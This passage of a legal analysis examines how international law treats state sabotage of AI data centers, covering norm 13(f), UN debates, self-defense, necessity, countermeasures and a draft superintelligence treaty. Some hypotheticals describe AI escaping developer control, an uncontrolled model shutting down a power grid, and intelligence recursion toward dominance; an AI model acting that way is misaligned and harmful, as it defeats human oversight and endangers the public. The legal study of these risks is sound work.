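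State B should find out what classification it had given the site by the day of the operation. Norm 13(f) sets no deadline for designating infrastructure as critical, but a designation announced after the attack will look as if State B made it to support its case. State C cannot designate the site on State B's behalf, because the experts refer to infrastructure within a state's own jurisdiction.

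### A site that serves hospitals and banks, and one that only trains models

Designation does not determine whether a data center provides services to the public. A site that runs hospital records or bank payments clearly provides them, even if a private company owns it. The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf show that a strike can impair a service without stopping it entirely. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that mobile and phone banking failed intermittently at two large banks, while the ride-hailing service Careem took 48 hours to recover fully.

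A cluster that only trains models has no outside users. State B could argue that the public will use the finished model, but a future product is weaker evidence of a public service than a payment system that failed. State B would have a stronger case if the site ran a popular chatbot, because the site would already serve the public. But the 2021 experts justified the norm by the need to protect "vital functions", and State A would say that people can manage without a chatbot for 10 days. That reply would be much less convincing if doctors or emergency services relied on the model.

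The table applies norm 13(f) to the worked case, assuming that State B had designated the site as critical and that State A broke an international obligation.

| Variant | Site that only trains models | Site that also serves hospitals and banks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Outside the norm, because State A damages and impairs nothing | Outside the norm, unless the intrusion disrupts services |
| Corruption | Arguable, if altering a model counts as damage | Within the norm if the hospitals or banks depend on the model |
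| Outage | Probably outside, because no public service stops | Within the norm if their services fail |
| Erasure | Arguable, if deleting files counts as damage | Within the norm if their services need the deleted files |
| Destruction | Within the norm if deliberate damage alone is enough | Within the norm |

### What UN members have said about AI and data centers

The July 2025 report mentions both data centers and AI, but in its chapter on threats. Members expressed concern that data centers and cloud services are increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity "which may have widespread consequences". They also stressed the need to secure AI systems and the data used to train them. Securing training data clearly includes protecting it from poisoning, and State B could argue that securing an AI system includes protecting its weights.

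Members did not classify data centers as critical infrastructure in that report, and they repeated that each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. State B can cite the report as evidence that governments knew of the danger, but not as agreement that attacks on AI data centers are unlawful.

The discussion now continues in the Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cyber security. Vihul explains in *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* that the forum works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases and a final year of review. In each of the first four years, members meet for one week in plenary and one week in thematic groups. International law gets about one day of the plenary. The forum decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

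At the first substantive plenary, in July 2026, Iran accused the United States and Israel of using cyber and physical means to attack its data centers and AI infrastructure during the war that began in February. It listed both as critical infrastructure. Israel replied that its operations complied with international law and took place in an armed conflict. The American delegate did not address the individual allegations but told Iran, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing." AI infrastructure has now entered the UN debate as a target, but because the exchange concerned wartime attacks, it offers little guidance on peacetime law.

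Most speakers who raised AI were worried about attackers using it. Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* pointed to security flaws in AI tools themselves. China proposed global standards for testing the risks of large models, while New Zealand and Israel warned against duplicating other UN work on AI. *The UN’s Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle* (Pavlova and Painter, 2025) reports that the United States and Israel had opposed detailed treatment of AI in the earlier working group.

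The next opportunity is the thematic groups' meetings, which Global Partners Digital (2026) lists for December 7–11, 2026. Australia wants critical infrastructure to be an early focus of the group on security challenges. France originally sought a group dedicated to the resilience of critical infrastructure and computer networks, according to Pavlova and Painter, but members agreed on a much broader remit.

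### Proposals for a stronger rule

According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan asked the July plenary for clear international commitments that critical infrastructure, especially health care, energy and water, must remain "strictly off-limits" in peace and war. A proposal in the Cyber Policy Portal calls for states to agree on a common definition of critical infrastructure, then consider banning cyber operations that knowingly or intentionally damage or impair it. Such a ban could remove norm 13(f)'s requirement that the operation already break another rule.

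The common definition would be difficult to negotiate. Governments value the right to designate their own infrastructure, but a rival would be unlikely to accept a binding ban that another state could extend to any building it chose. States that fear a competitor's AI program would also have a reason to keep training sites out of the definition. Hospitals and water systems would probably be much easier to agree on.

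Russia wants a general treaty on cyber security, and NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that in July Russia again pressed for binding agreements. China also called for new international rules. The United States rejected the idea, arguing that a binding agreement is impossible while some members attack others.

Pavlova and Painter similarly object that states that ignore political commitments also ignore treaties, and that negotiating a treaty would reopen 20 years of agreements. This is a good reason not to expect a treaty to stop attacks, but they overlook what a treaty could do for the victim. Under a binding ban, State B could demand reparation and take countermeasures without proving that sovereignty is a rule. State B would have this advantage only against states that joined, so a treaty without the United States would give it no new claim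 against Washington.

The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to produce a treaty. Pavlova and Painter note that Russia could instead take its proposal to the General Assembly, as it did with the cybercrime convention. A small group led by Russia blocked even a checklist for carrying out the existing norms, and Russia compared public discussion of critical infrastructure to revealing a chess strategy mid-game.

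Inverarity cites the Amazon strikes to argue that data centers and undersea cables need an international legal framework to protect them. But a peacetime missile strike on a data center already violates the ban on the use of force. A new rule would add more protection against outages and the corruption or erasure of data, which some governments do not regard as breaches of international law.

Vihul's proposals need less agreement. Under one, members would submit written views on realistic cases, including disruptive operations against critical infrastructure. The UN would then publish where they agree, where they differ and why, without requiring consensus. A good case would be an intruder erasing 60 days of AI training, because governments would have to say whether they regard the loss of data alone as a breach. Vihul also suggests annual reports on how states apply international law to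 cyber operations, and a voluntary review of whether their conduct matches their stated positions.

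## Weigh the justifications the attacking state may offer

State A may admit the operation and argue that international law permitted or excused it, but few grounds are available. Self-defense, UN Security Council authorization or State B's consent could justify even a use of force. For sabotage that falls short of a use of force, State A can also plead necessity or call the operation a countermeasure.

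### State A's best case

State A's strongest argument is that the data center was about to give State B irresistible power or produce an AI that nobody could control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out this reasoning in defense of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the technology peacefully. The most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, but the developers could also lose control of the AI, which would threaten their allies too.

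Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. But the UN Charter's test for self-defense is an armed attack, not an act of war.

The forecast is also disputed. Delaney notes that even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, since governments can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks. A rival that stayed only slightly behind would probably keep its power. A state with a decisive lead might also find that subduing its rival was not worthwhile. State A does not have to settle this debate, but every legal ground requires it to show more than a possible danger.

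### How early a state may defend itself

Some lawyers read the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 literally and conclude that a state may not use force until it has suffered an attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* lists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among them. On this reading, State A's claim fails because State B has not attacked anyone.

The competing view relies on the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered American territory to attack Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that self-defense required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this formula to decide when an attack is imminent, although the British were responding to attacks that were already under way.

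A literal reading of Webster's words would leave almost no time to stop a cyber operation. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) reports that most of its experts therefore preferred a "last window of opportunity" test, which Rule 73 of the 2017 edition keeps. Under this test, a state may act once the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts. That point may come long before the attack.

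The experts give the example of a plot to blow up a country's main oil pipeline by cyber means within two weeks. The victim has incontrovertible evidence of the plan but does not know which vulnerability the attackers will use, so it cannot protect the pipeline. It knows when and where the attackers will meet. The experts would allow a strike on the meeting if no milder measure would work.

The same experts ruled out preventive strikes, meaning force against a state that lacks either the means or the intent to attack. Even a hostile state with devastating cyber weapons is not a lawful target until it has decided to use them. O'Meara finds that states and scholars almost universally reject preventive self-defense. Many scholars support acting against imminent attacks, but state practice is inconclusive, and the last-window test has only limited support. State A would therefore be relying on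 a disputed test even if the facts supported its case.

Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, tries to identify the last window for self-defense by examining how states develop and launch cyber weapons. Training an AI model usually happens earlier, before anyone has chosen a weapon or a target.

### The Osirak reactor

The clearest precedent against State A is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor on June 7, 1981. Israel argued that it acted in self-defense to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted for it.

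The Council also recognized the right of Iraq "and all other States" to pursue technological and nuclear development for peaceful purposes. State B could quote that passage to defend its AI program. State A would answer that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency called satisfactory. No comparable agency can vouch for State B's data center. This difference is real, though State B could reduce it by inviting inspectors, and a lack of inspections does not prove a plan to attack.

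The resolution does not mention imminence, so it does not establish how close a threat must be. But it is strong evidence that fear of a future capability, even a nuclear weapon, was not enough to justify an attack.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel had much more evidence of Iran's hostility than State A has of State B's. According to a commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and over 180 missiles that October. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined by striking nuclear facilities. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) considers the strikes unlawful and reports that the two governments' letters to the UN relied on anticipatory and collective self-defense.

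Defenders of the 2025 strikes offer two arguments. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* treats the strikes as a response to an imminent attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, so Israel did not have to show imminence again. Zipperstein and Tucker, in *The Legality of Operation "Rising Lion"*, accept both arguments. State A cannot use the second argument, because it was at peace with State B.

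On the first argument, Federica D'Alessandra told the International Bar Association for *Airstrikes on Iran* that the strikes' legality depended on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon, which could justify a last-window response. A large stock of enriched uranium would not have been enough by itself. By analogy, State A would have to show that State B was turning its AI into a means of attack, and a growing stock of chips would not prove that.

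The United States and Israel struck Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Shany and Cohen report a broad consensus among international lawyers that this operation was unlawful. Michael Schmitt, who had been open to a self-defense argument in 2025, saw no similar justification this time. Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no attack by Iran was imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding", and that attacking during negotiations was hardly necessary. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), however, defends the operation.

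American officials gave several reasons for attacking Iran. The ambassador to the UN described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks, and President Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would probably retaliate against American bases. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines this last claim. If the law accepted it, State A could create its own emergency by waiting for an ally to threaten State B.

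State A might cite the support of Canada and Australia for the 2026 operation, and the fact that several other Western governments declined to judge its legality. This is weak evidence of a new rule. Belgium's foreign minister, for example, called the operation justified for global security but conceded that it did not comply with the law, which is the opposite of *opinio juris*. Spain and Italy rejected the operation's legality, and China, Russia and the African Union condemned it. If State A were China, State B would quote China's own condemnation. If State A were the United States, it could cite its conduct toward Iran, but that would not show that other states accept the rule.

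### What State A would have to know about State B

State A needs evidence of capability, intent and timing to meet even the last-window test. Capability means the system can carry out or directly support an armed attack, or will soon be able to. A model that would make State B rich does not qualify, nor does one that might help design weapons years later.

Intent means that State B's government has decided to attack State A. Hendrycks and Khoja quote AI executives who expect a temporary lead to become a lasting one. They also argue that rivals cannot trust each other's assurances, which explains why State A is afraid. Neither the companies' forecasts nor this distrust shows that State B's government has decided to attack. An order to disable State A's nuclear forces as soon as the model was ready would be much better evidence.

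State A has to explain why it could not wait. Delaney notes that there may be no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage, because computing power and capabilities can grow gradually. Even when making the case for lawful sabotage in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Corn and Jensen do not claim that an attack is imminent.

The sabotage must also be capable of averting the attack. Suppose the site has 120 days of training left when State A ruins 20,000 of its 100,000 chips. If speed depends only on the number of chips, the remaining 80,000 need 120 × 100/80 = 150 days. The sabotage delays the training by 30 days, during which State B can order replacements or move the work elsewhere. State A would have to show that those 30 days made an effective defense possible.

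Self-defense is a poor fit for the fear that State B will lose control of its AI, because an accident that State B is trying to prevent is not an attack it has decided to make. The plea of necessity fits better, since it does not depend on hostile intent.

### The plea of necessity

Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility sets out the plea in negative terms, because states should rarely be able to use it. State A would have to show all of the following:

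- It was protecting an essential interest.
- A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest.
- The operation was the only way to protect it.
- The operation did not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or of the international community.
- State A had not contributed substantially to the situation.
- The obligation it broke does not itself rule out the plea.

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual states only the first three conditions, but Schaller (2017) points out in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that the rule's commentary also includes the conditions on other states' interests and on contribution.

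The survival of a state is an essential interest, and losing it would be grave, but imminence is harder to prove. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment. Hungary had stopped building dams on the Danube that it had agreed by treaty to build, because it feared grave environmental harm. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is still "certain and inevitable", but it rejected Hungary's plea.

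State A's forecast holds only if the training succeeds, the model gives State B a decisive advantage, and State B then uses the model against State A or loses control of it. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. That figure concerns what a government would believe. The actual danger could be greater or smaller, and neither the belief nor the estimate shows that a catastrophe is certain.

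State A can reply that the International Law Commission allows "a measure of uncertainty" if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril. Schaller discusses Caroline Foster's view that the imminence test should be looser when the science is uncertain than when the harm depends on a person's decision. This view would help State A more if it fears loss of control, which is partly a scientific question, than if it fears that State B will decide to seek domination. Schaller warns against extending such leniency to cyber incidents, because states could act on mistaken fears and escalate.

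The "only way" condition is also strict. State A may not choose sabotage merely because other measures are costlier or less convenient. It would have to explain why talks, inspections, sanctions or better protection of its own systems could not work. The condition on contribution may defeat the plea if State A is running a similar project. A state that helped create an AI race cannot easily present the race as an emergency that others caused, especially if the sabotage puts its own companies ahead.

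State A has some grounds to dispute the condition on other states' interests. Schaller finds little state practice showing that customary law requires weighing those interests, although Article 25 includes the condition. Even if State A won that point, it would still have to meet the other conditions.

### Why necessity cannot excuse force but might excuse sabotage

Under Article 26, no plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory rule. The standard example of such a rule is the ban on aggression, the most serious form of unlawful force. Without this limit, a state could invade its neighbor and cite its own fear as justification. Schaller treats the whole ban on force as peremptory, so that only the Charter's exceptions can justify a use of force. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 leaves open whether necessity could justify force. State A should therefore not rely on necessity for the destruction variant.

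The plea could in principle cover the outage, the erasure or the corruption, provided the operation does not amount to a use of force. Corruption is the hardest to defend, since hidden flaws in a powerful model could make it more likely to escape control. Theft does not remove the danger, because the model keeps running.

The outage could be lawful on different facts. Suppose a model at the site has escaped the company's control and is shutting down State A's power grid, and State B cannot stop it. No hospital depends on the site, and State A causes the 10-day outage because nothing else would stop the model in time. The peril is present and State A's response is limited, so the plea is strong. It would be much weaker if State A erased 60 days of training because a model might become dangerous the following year.

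Secrecy would count against State A. Schaller proposes, as a model for cyber emergencies, the procedures that states adopted after Britain bombed the wrecked oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 to burn off its oil. These require a state to consult those affected, notify them of its measures and weigh the damage it may cause. Britain bombed the ship only after trying to contain a spill that everyone could see, and no government protested. A state that secretly sabotages a data center on the basis of a forecast gives its victim no chance to correct a mistake.

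Even if a state successfully pleads necessity, Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate the victim for material loss. State B could still ask for the $288 million that the erasure cost.

### Countermeasures need an earlier wrong

State A may take countermeasures only in response to a breach that State B has already committed, and no general rule of international law prohibits a state or its companies from developing advanced AI. State A's loss of economic or military standing is not a breach by State B.

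State B could commit a separate wrong during its AI program. It might steal State A's research by disabling State A's computers, or threaten to use its new AI to seize territory, which could be an unlawful threat of force. It might also know that a model running in its territory was damaging State A's systems and do nothing. In each case, State A could respond to that particular breach within the limits on countermeasures, but the breach would not make training AI unlawful in itself.

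### Authorization by the Security Council

The Security Council can authorize action that State A may not take alone. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it first decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations and communications. If it considers those inadequate, it may authorize force under Article 42. UN members must carry out its binding decisions.

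These powers do not depend on an imminent armed attack, so the Council could act much earlier than a state defending itself. The 2013 Tallinn Manual gives the example of a state that ignores the Council's demands to stop developing nuclear weapons and withstands sanctions, in which case the Council could authorize other states to disrupt the program by cyber means. The Council has also declared terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction in general to be threats to the peace, and it could say the same of superintelligence.

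The obstacle is political, because a resolution of this kind needs the support of nine of the Security Council's fifteen members and any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China can therefore both protect their own projects. A failed resolution gives State A no authority to act, however many members voted for it.

### Consent through a treaty

State B could also agree in advance to let others intervene. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let parties take "Protective Actions" if credible evidence showed that someone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intended to. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military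 strikes on AI hardware.

Under the draft's safeguards, a party must first try approaches such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in urgent cases. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it must publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions for ending them. The treaty's executive council would review each action. Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as provocative or retaliate against it.

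If States A and B had both joined the treaty, State A could argue that State B had consented to the sabotage. State B might reply that it had since withdrawn its consent, or that a general promise does not authorize a particular attack. Lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent in advance to force on its territory, so the treaty would need to specify whether a state can withdraw its consent and which attacks that consent covers.

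Article XII also covers states that have not joined, but it cannot bind them without their consent. If State B did not join, its rights under the Charter would not change. To avoid this problem, the draft states that self-defense under Article 51 may require preemptive action against superintelligence. The parties can adopt that interpretation among themselves but cannot impose it on State B.

If nearly every state joined the treaty and said that the law already permitted such actions, a court might still treat this as evidence that the understanding of self-defense had changed. But the states most likely to stay out would be those with the projects the treaty aims to stop, and their objections would weigh against such a change.

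### Whether the law is too strict for this danger

The best argument for changing the law is that self-defense may come too late. An ordinary attack leaves the victim some means of fighting back, but a superintelligent system might disable State A's forces in its first operation. Waiting until an attack was imminent could therefore mean waiting until defense was impossible. Shany and Cohen make a similar argument about Iran. They write that when the Security Council is paralyzed, under current law a threatened state must wait until a mortal attack is imminent or under way. They describe a possible "right to self-preservation" against existential threats, which would go beyond the ordinary rules.

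The International Court of Justice came closest to supporting this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival was at stake. But that passage is limited to self-defense, so it gives no right to attack a state that is only acquiring a capability.

State A might instead concede that the sabotage was illegal but call it legitimate, as some governments did for NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. This may reduce political criticism, but it would not be a legal defense, and State A would still owe reparation.

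Davit Khachatryan gives the main reply in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. He argues that the logic of letting a state strike based on its own assessment of another's future capability has "no limiting principle". In an AI race, State A could use this logic to justify sabotaging State B's site because B might win, and B could use it to justify sabotaging A's site first. A third state with no serious AI program could use it to justify attacking both.

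Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge part of this risk. They write that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could drive states toward early or mistaken escalation, and that a state with a weak AI program might prefer outright preventive war. They hope that inspections, agreed warning signs and gradual responses would make the rivalry more stable. That is a good reason to negotiate such arrangements, but it also shows why a unilateral right to attack would be dangerous without them.

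Khachatryan's reply is stronger as long as the forecast is disputed and the state making it stands to gain from sabotage. It does not resolve cases where the danger is proven but a veto prevents the Security Council from addressing it. The exceptions that come closest to covering such cases are necessity, for limited acts against a system already causing harm, and self-defense, once another state is committed to attack.

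### Regulating the period before war

In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (the law or ethics of preparing for war justly), Lubin (2025) proposes that international law pay much more attention to how states prepare for war. Existing law deals mainly with starting wars and fighting them, but military engineers may build unlawful conduct into a system years before a war begins. Lubin imagines a drone fleet whose AI learned from battles in open country. In a crowded city it mistakes people repairing rooftop antennas for fighters, and it sends commanders more alerts than they can check.

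Some rules already apply in peacetime. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires its parties to review whether new weapons would be lawful. But the United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined, and few parties publicly acknowledge carrying out such reviews. Lubin suggests that states could write a new treaty for some technologies, such as military AI, and interpret existing obligations more broadly for others.

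Such rules could restrain both sides in the worked case. State B might have to test a military model before relying on it, while State A might face limits on planting malware in foreign computers before any conflict. If State B broke the rules, State A would also have grounds for a legal complaint long before an armed attack, which is rare under current law.

Lubin's proposal would cover less of State B's commercial research, because it concerns military preparations. A privately owned training run might fall outside the rules until State B's armed forces took an interest in the model. Lubin also leaves open how to define war preparations and how to monitor work that governments keep secret. State A could not verify compliance without access to the data center, and State B would have good reason to fear that inspectors might also be looking for ways to sabotage it.

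## Choose a lawful response short of force

State B's response must be lawful even if State A is clearly responsible for the operation. What State B must show depends on the response it chooses. It can use retorsion even if State A broke no law. To plead necessity, it must show that it faces a grave danger, but it need not identify the attacker. To take countermeasures, it must show that there was a breach and correctly identify the state responsible. Court judgments and Security Council resolutions also depend on the consent or votes of other governments.

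### Retorsion

State B may protest, accuse State A in public, expel its diplomats, indict its hackers or stop selling it chips, as long as the step breaks no treaty or customary rule. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* adds technical responses, such as warning individual operatives, watching intruders inside a decoy system and slowing hostile operations.

States other than the victim may also take acts of retorsion, because these acts are lawful in themselves. In a CCDCOE scenario, a state whose hospitals and courts suffer a ransomware campaign asks its allies to make a joint public accusation, impose travel bans and asset freezes on the hackers, and attack the responsible state's cyber forces. On the facts given, CCDCOE considers the first two measures lawful for every ally, but not the third.

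Sanctions need the most care because some of them break legal obligations. Freezing a hacker's bank account may infringe human rights or an investment treaty. Freezing the reserves of State A's central bank is harder to defend as retorsion, since such property is generally immune. A trade embargo may conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if both states are members. When the European Community and others banned Argentine imports in 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, governments disputed whether the national security exception in the trade rules covered the ban. State B could face the same dispute over an embargo on chips.

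The record of retorsion against state hackers is mixed. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing from American companies, and in 2015, under threat of sanctions, China agreed to stop commercial cyber theft. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen sharply, though it attributed the drop partly to reforms inside China. By the end of 2018 American prosecutors were again charging Chinese hackers with large-scale theft of trade secrets.

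Expulsions have achieved less. The United States expelled 35 Russian officials in December 2016 over interference in its election, but Russian intelligence later broke into American government networks through software made by SolarWinds. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022 after a cyberattack on government services. Within days another attack hit its border control system, and Albania blamed Iran again.

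State B should therefore not expect retorsion alone to end an outage, but it can use retorsion quickly and cheaply, even on incomplete evidence.

### Countermeasures step by step

Under Article 22 of the articles on state responsibility, an otherwise unlawful act is not wrongful if it is a valid countermeasure. Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions, and *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission's official commentary, explains them. Rules 20 to 25 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 apply much the same conditions to cyber operations.

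Almost none of this has been publicly tested in cyberspace. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* found in 2025 that no state had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, although some may have carried one out in secret. The leading cases on countermeasures concern airlines, dams and trade.

**State A must already have breached an obligation it owed to State B.** The test is objective, so State B's response is wrongful if State B is mistaken about either the breach or who committed it.

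A countermeasure must aim to make State A stop its unlawful conduct and repair the damage, not to punish it. State B does not have to respond in kind. It could respond to an outage by suspending an aviation agreement, though a response related to the original wrong is easier to defend as necessary and proportionate.

State B must first **demand** that State A stop and make reparation. It will usually have done this already if the two governments have been negotiating over the incident.

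**Notice and an offer to talk.** State B must also give notice of its decision to take countermeasures, and it must offer to negotiate. It may send the demand and the notice on the same day.

State B may take urgent countermeasures without notice if they are needed to preserve its rights, but the wording of Article 52 still requires it to demand first that the responsible state meet its obligations. The Commission's example is a freeze on bank accounts, which the other state could avoid by withdrawing its money as soon as it had notice. A cyber unit could abandon a server just as fast. Britain goes further. Its attorney general said in 2018 that a state does not always have to give notice before a covert cyber countermeasure, because notice could expose secret capabilities.

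**Proportionality.** A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights affected. Financial loss is not the only measure. In the 1978 *Air Service Agreement* case, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure did more financial harm, but the tribunal accepted it because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube in response to Hungary's breach was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

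If several measures would be effective, State B should choose one it can undo, such as locking State A's operators out of a server rather than wiping it. This duty is not absolute, but irreparable damage starts to look like punishment.

**Obligations that State B must still respect.** A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, infringe fundamental human rights or break any peremptory rule. It must also respect the protection of embassies, so State B could not break into the archives on State A's embassy servers. State B must still follow any dispute settlement procedure that covers the dispute. WTO members, for example, need the organization's authorization before suspending trade concessions in response to a breach of its rules.

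**A countermeasure against State A does not excuse a wrong to State D.** If State B disables a server in State D, it needs a separate justification, such as State D's own failure to stop the attack. State B may, however, harm others' interests without breaching their rights. If it suspends a trade agreement with State A and an importer goes bankrupt, the importer's home state cannot complain on that ground alone. But investors may have rights of their own. In *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States, and the tribunal held that the tax could not take away rights that a trade treaty gave directly to American investors.

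State B must stop its countermeasures as soon as State A has both ended the wrong and made reparation. If the outage is over but State A refuses to pay compensation, countermeasures may continue. State B must suspend them if the wrong has ended and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, unless State A obstructs the proceedings. Referring the dispute to the Security Council does not require suspension, because the Council is a political body.

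### When the victim does not regard the operation as a breach

The first of these conditions creates a problem for governments with a narrow view of sovereignty. Suppose State B is Britain and State A copies model weights from a British data center. Britain would have no rule of sovereignty to rely on, and the copying would involve no coercion, so Britain would have to accept that State A had broken no obligation. It would therefore have no legal basis for a countermeasure. Canada, New Zealand and the United States would have the same difficulty if the theft was ordinary espionage.

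An operation that corrupts a model raises the same problem for Britain unless it amounts to an intervention. The Netherlands or Germany could more easily take countermeasures once the company had to withdraw the model.

Britain's opinion would not bind a court, since the test is objective. But Britain would have to prove the breach, and State A would quote Britain's statements in reply.

Britain could still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, and its view of sovereignty widens the range of acts that qualify. If copying weights from abroad breaks no rule, British intelligence can copy State A's weights in return without needing a legal justification. China would not accept this reasoning, because its 2021 paper describes the intrusion itself as unlawful. Britain's narrower rule therefore lets it spy back, but doesn't let it force State A to delete the copied weights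 by doing something Britain considers unlawful, such as breaking a treaty.

Governments with a broad rule take the opposite risk. A member of the African Union could treat the theft as a breach and suspend a treaty. If a tribunal then held that espionage is lawful, the suspension would be the only wrongful act. The African Union's common position also doesn't address countermeasures, and neither does China's 2021 position. Delerue notes that in 2017 a Chinese delegate urged states not to introduce countermeasures into cyberspace. That would make it awkward for China to take countermeasures if an American operation sabotaged one of its data centers.

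### Help from states that were not injured

If State B lacks the skill to disable a foreign server, it might ask State C to do it. Whether State C may lawfully agree is one of the most disputed questions in this area, partly because governments use the term "collective countermeasures" for two things. Sometimes they mean help that the injured state has requested, whatever rule was broken. At other times they mean action by any state in response to a breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on aggression or genocide.

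Delerue reviewed 33 national positions and found that only eleven address countermeasures by states that were not injured. Their texts divide as follows:

- **Help at the victim's request is lawful.** Estonia argued in 2019 that uninjured states "may apply countermeasures to support the state directly affected", and in 2021 listed countermeasures among responses that "can be either individual or collective". Costa Rica (2023) allows them "upon request by the injured State" and for breaches of community obligations. Ireland (2023) accepts "third party or collective countermeasures" in limited circumstances, particularly for breaches of peremptory rules.
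- **Action is lawful for community obligations.** Poland (2022) accepts countermeasures "in pursuit of general interest". Austria (2024) and Colombia (2025) also allow them for breaches of obligations owed to all states, though Austria adds that cyber activities would rarely breach one.
- **The law is open or unsettled.** New Zealand (2020) is "open to the proposition" that a victim may ask for help in limited circumstances. Britain (2022) says states may consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" such requests. Denmark (2023) finds the question not "fully settled in state practice" but sees room for action when a community obligation is broken.
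- **Help is not lawful, at least yet.** France (2019) says that collective countermeasures "are not authorised". Canada (2022) does not see "sufficient State practice or opinio juris" to permit them.

Supporters of collective countermeasures argue mainly that some states are less able than others to respond alone. The 2007 attacks on Estonia lasted three weeks but probably fell short of an armed attack, so allies could not have used force in collective self-defense. If collective countermeasures were also banned, Estonia would have had to respond alone. Supporters add that a ban tempts victims to exaggerate, because they can get active help only by calling an incident an armed attack.

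The main authority against countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured is the Nicaragua judgment. The International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified countermeasures only by their victims, not by the United States. James Crawford, who completed the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, thought the answer might have been different if the victims had asked for help. The American measures also involved force, which is never allowed in a countermeasure. Many governments still distrust countermeasures by uninjured states because powerful states have long presented coercion as law enforcement.

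The analogy between collective countermeasures and collective self-defense is weaker than supporters suggest. Article 51 of the UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defense, but no treaty of comparable reach provides for collective countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission found that state practice on them was sparse and came from few states, and it left the question open. The newer statements have not produced a general rule either, since nine of the eleven states Delerue lists belong to the UN's Western or Eastern European groups.

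For the 10-day outage, State C could rely on Estonia's and Costa Rica's positions, and perhaps on Ireland's or New Zealand's. It could not rely on Poland's, because the duty to respect State B's sovereignty is owed to State B alone. If State A had destroyed the site in an act grave enough to count as aggression, Poland's position would help too.

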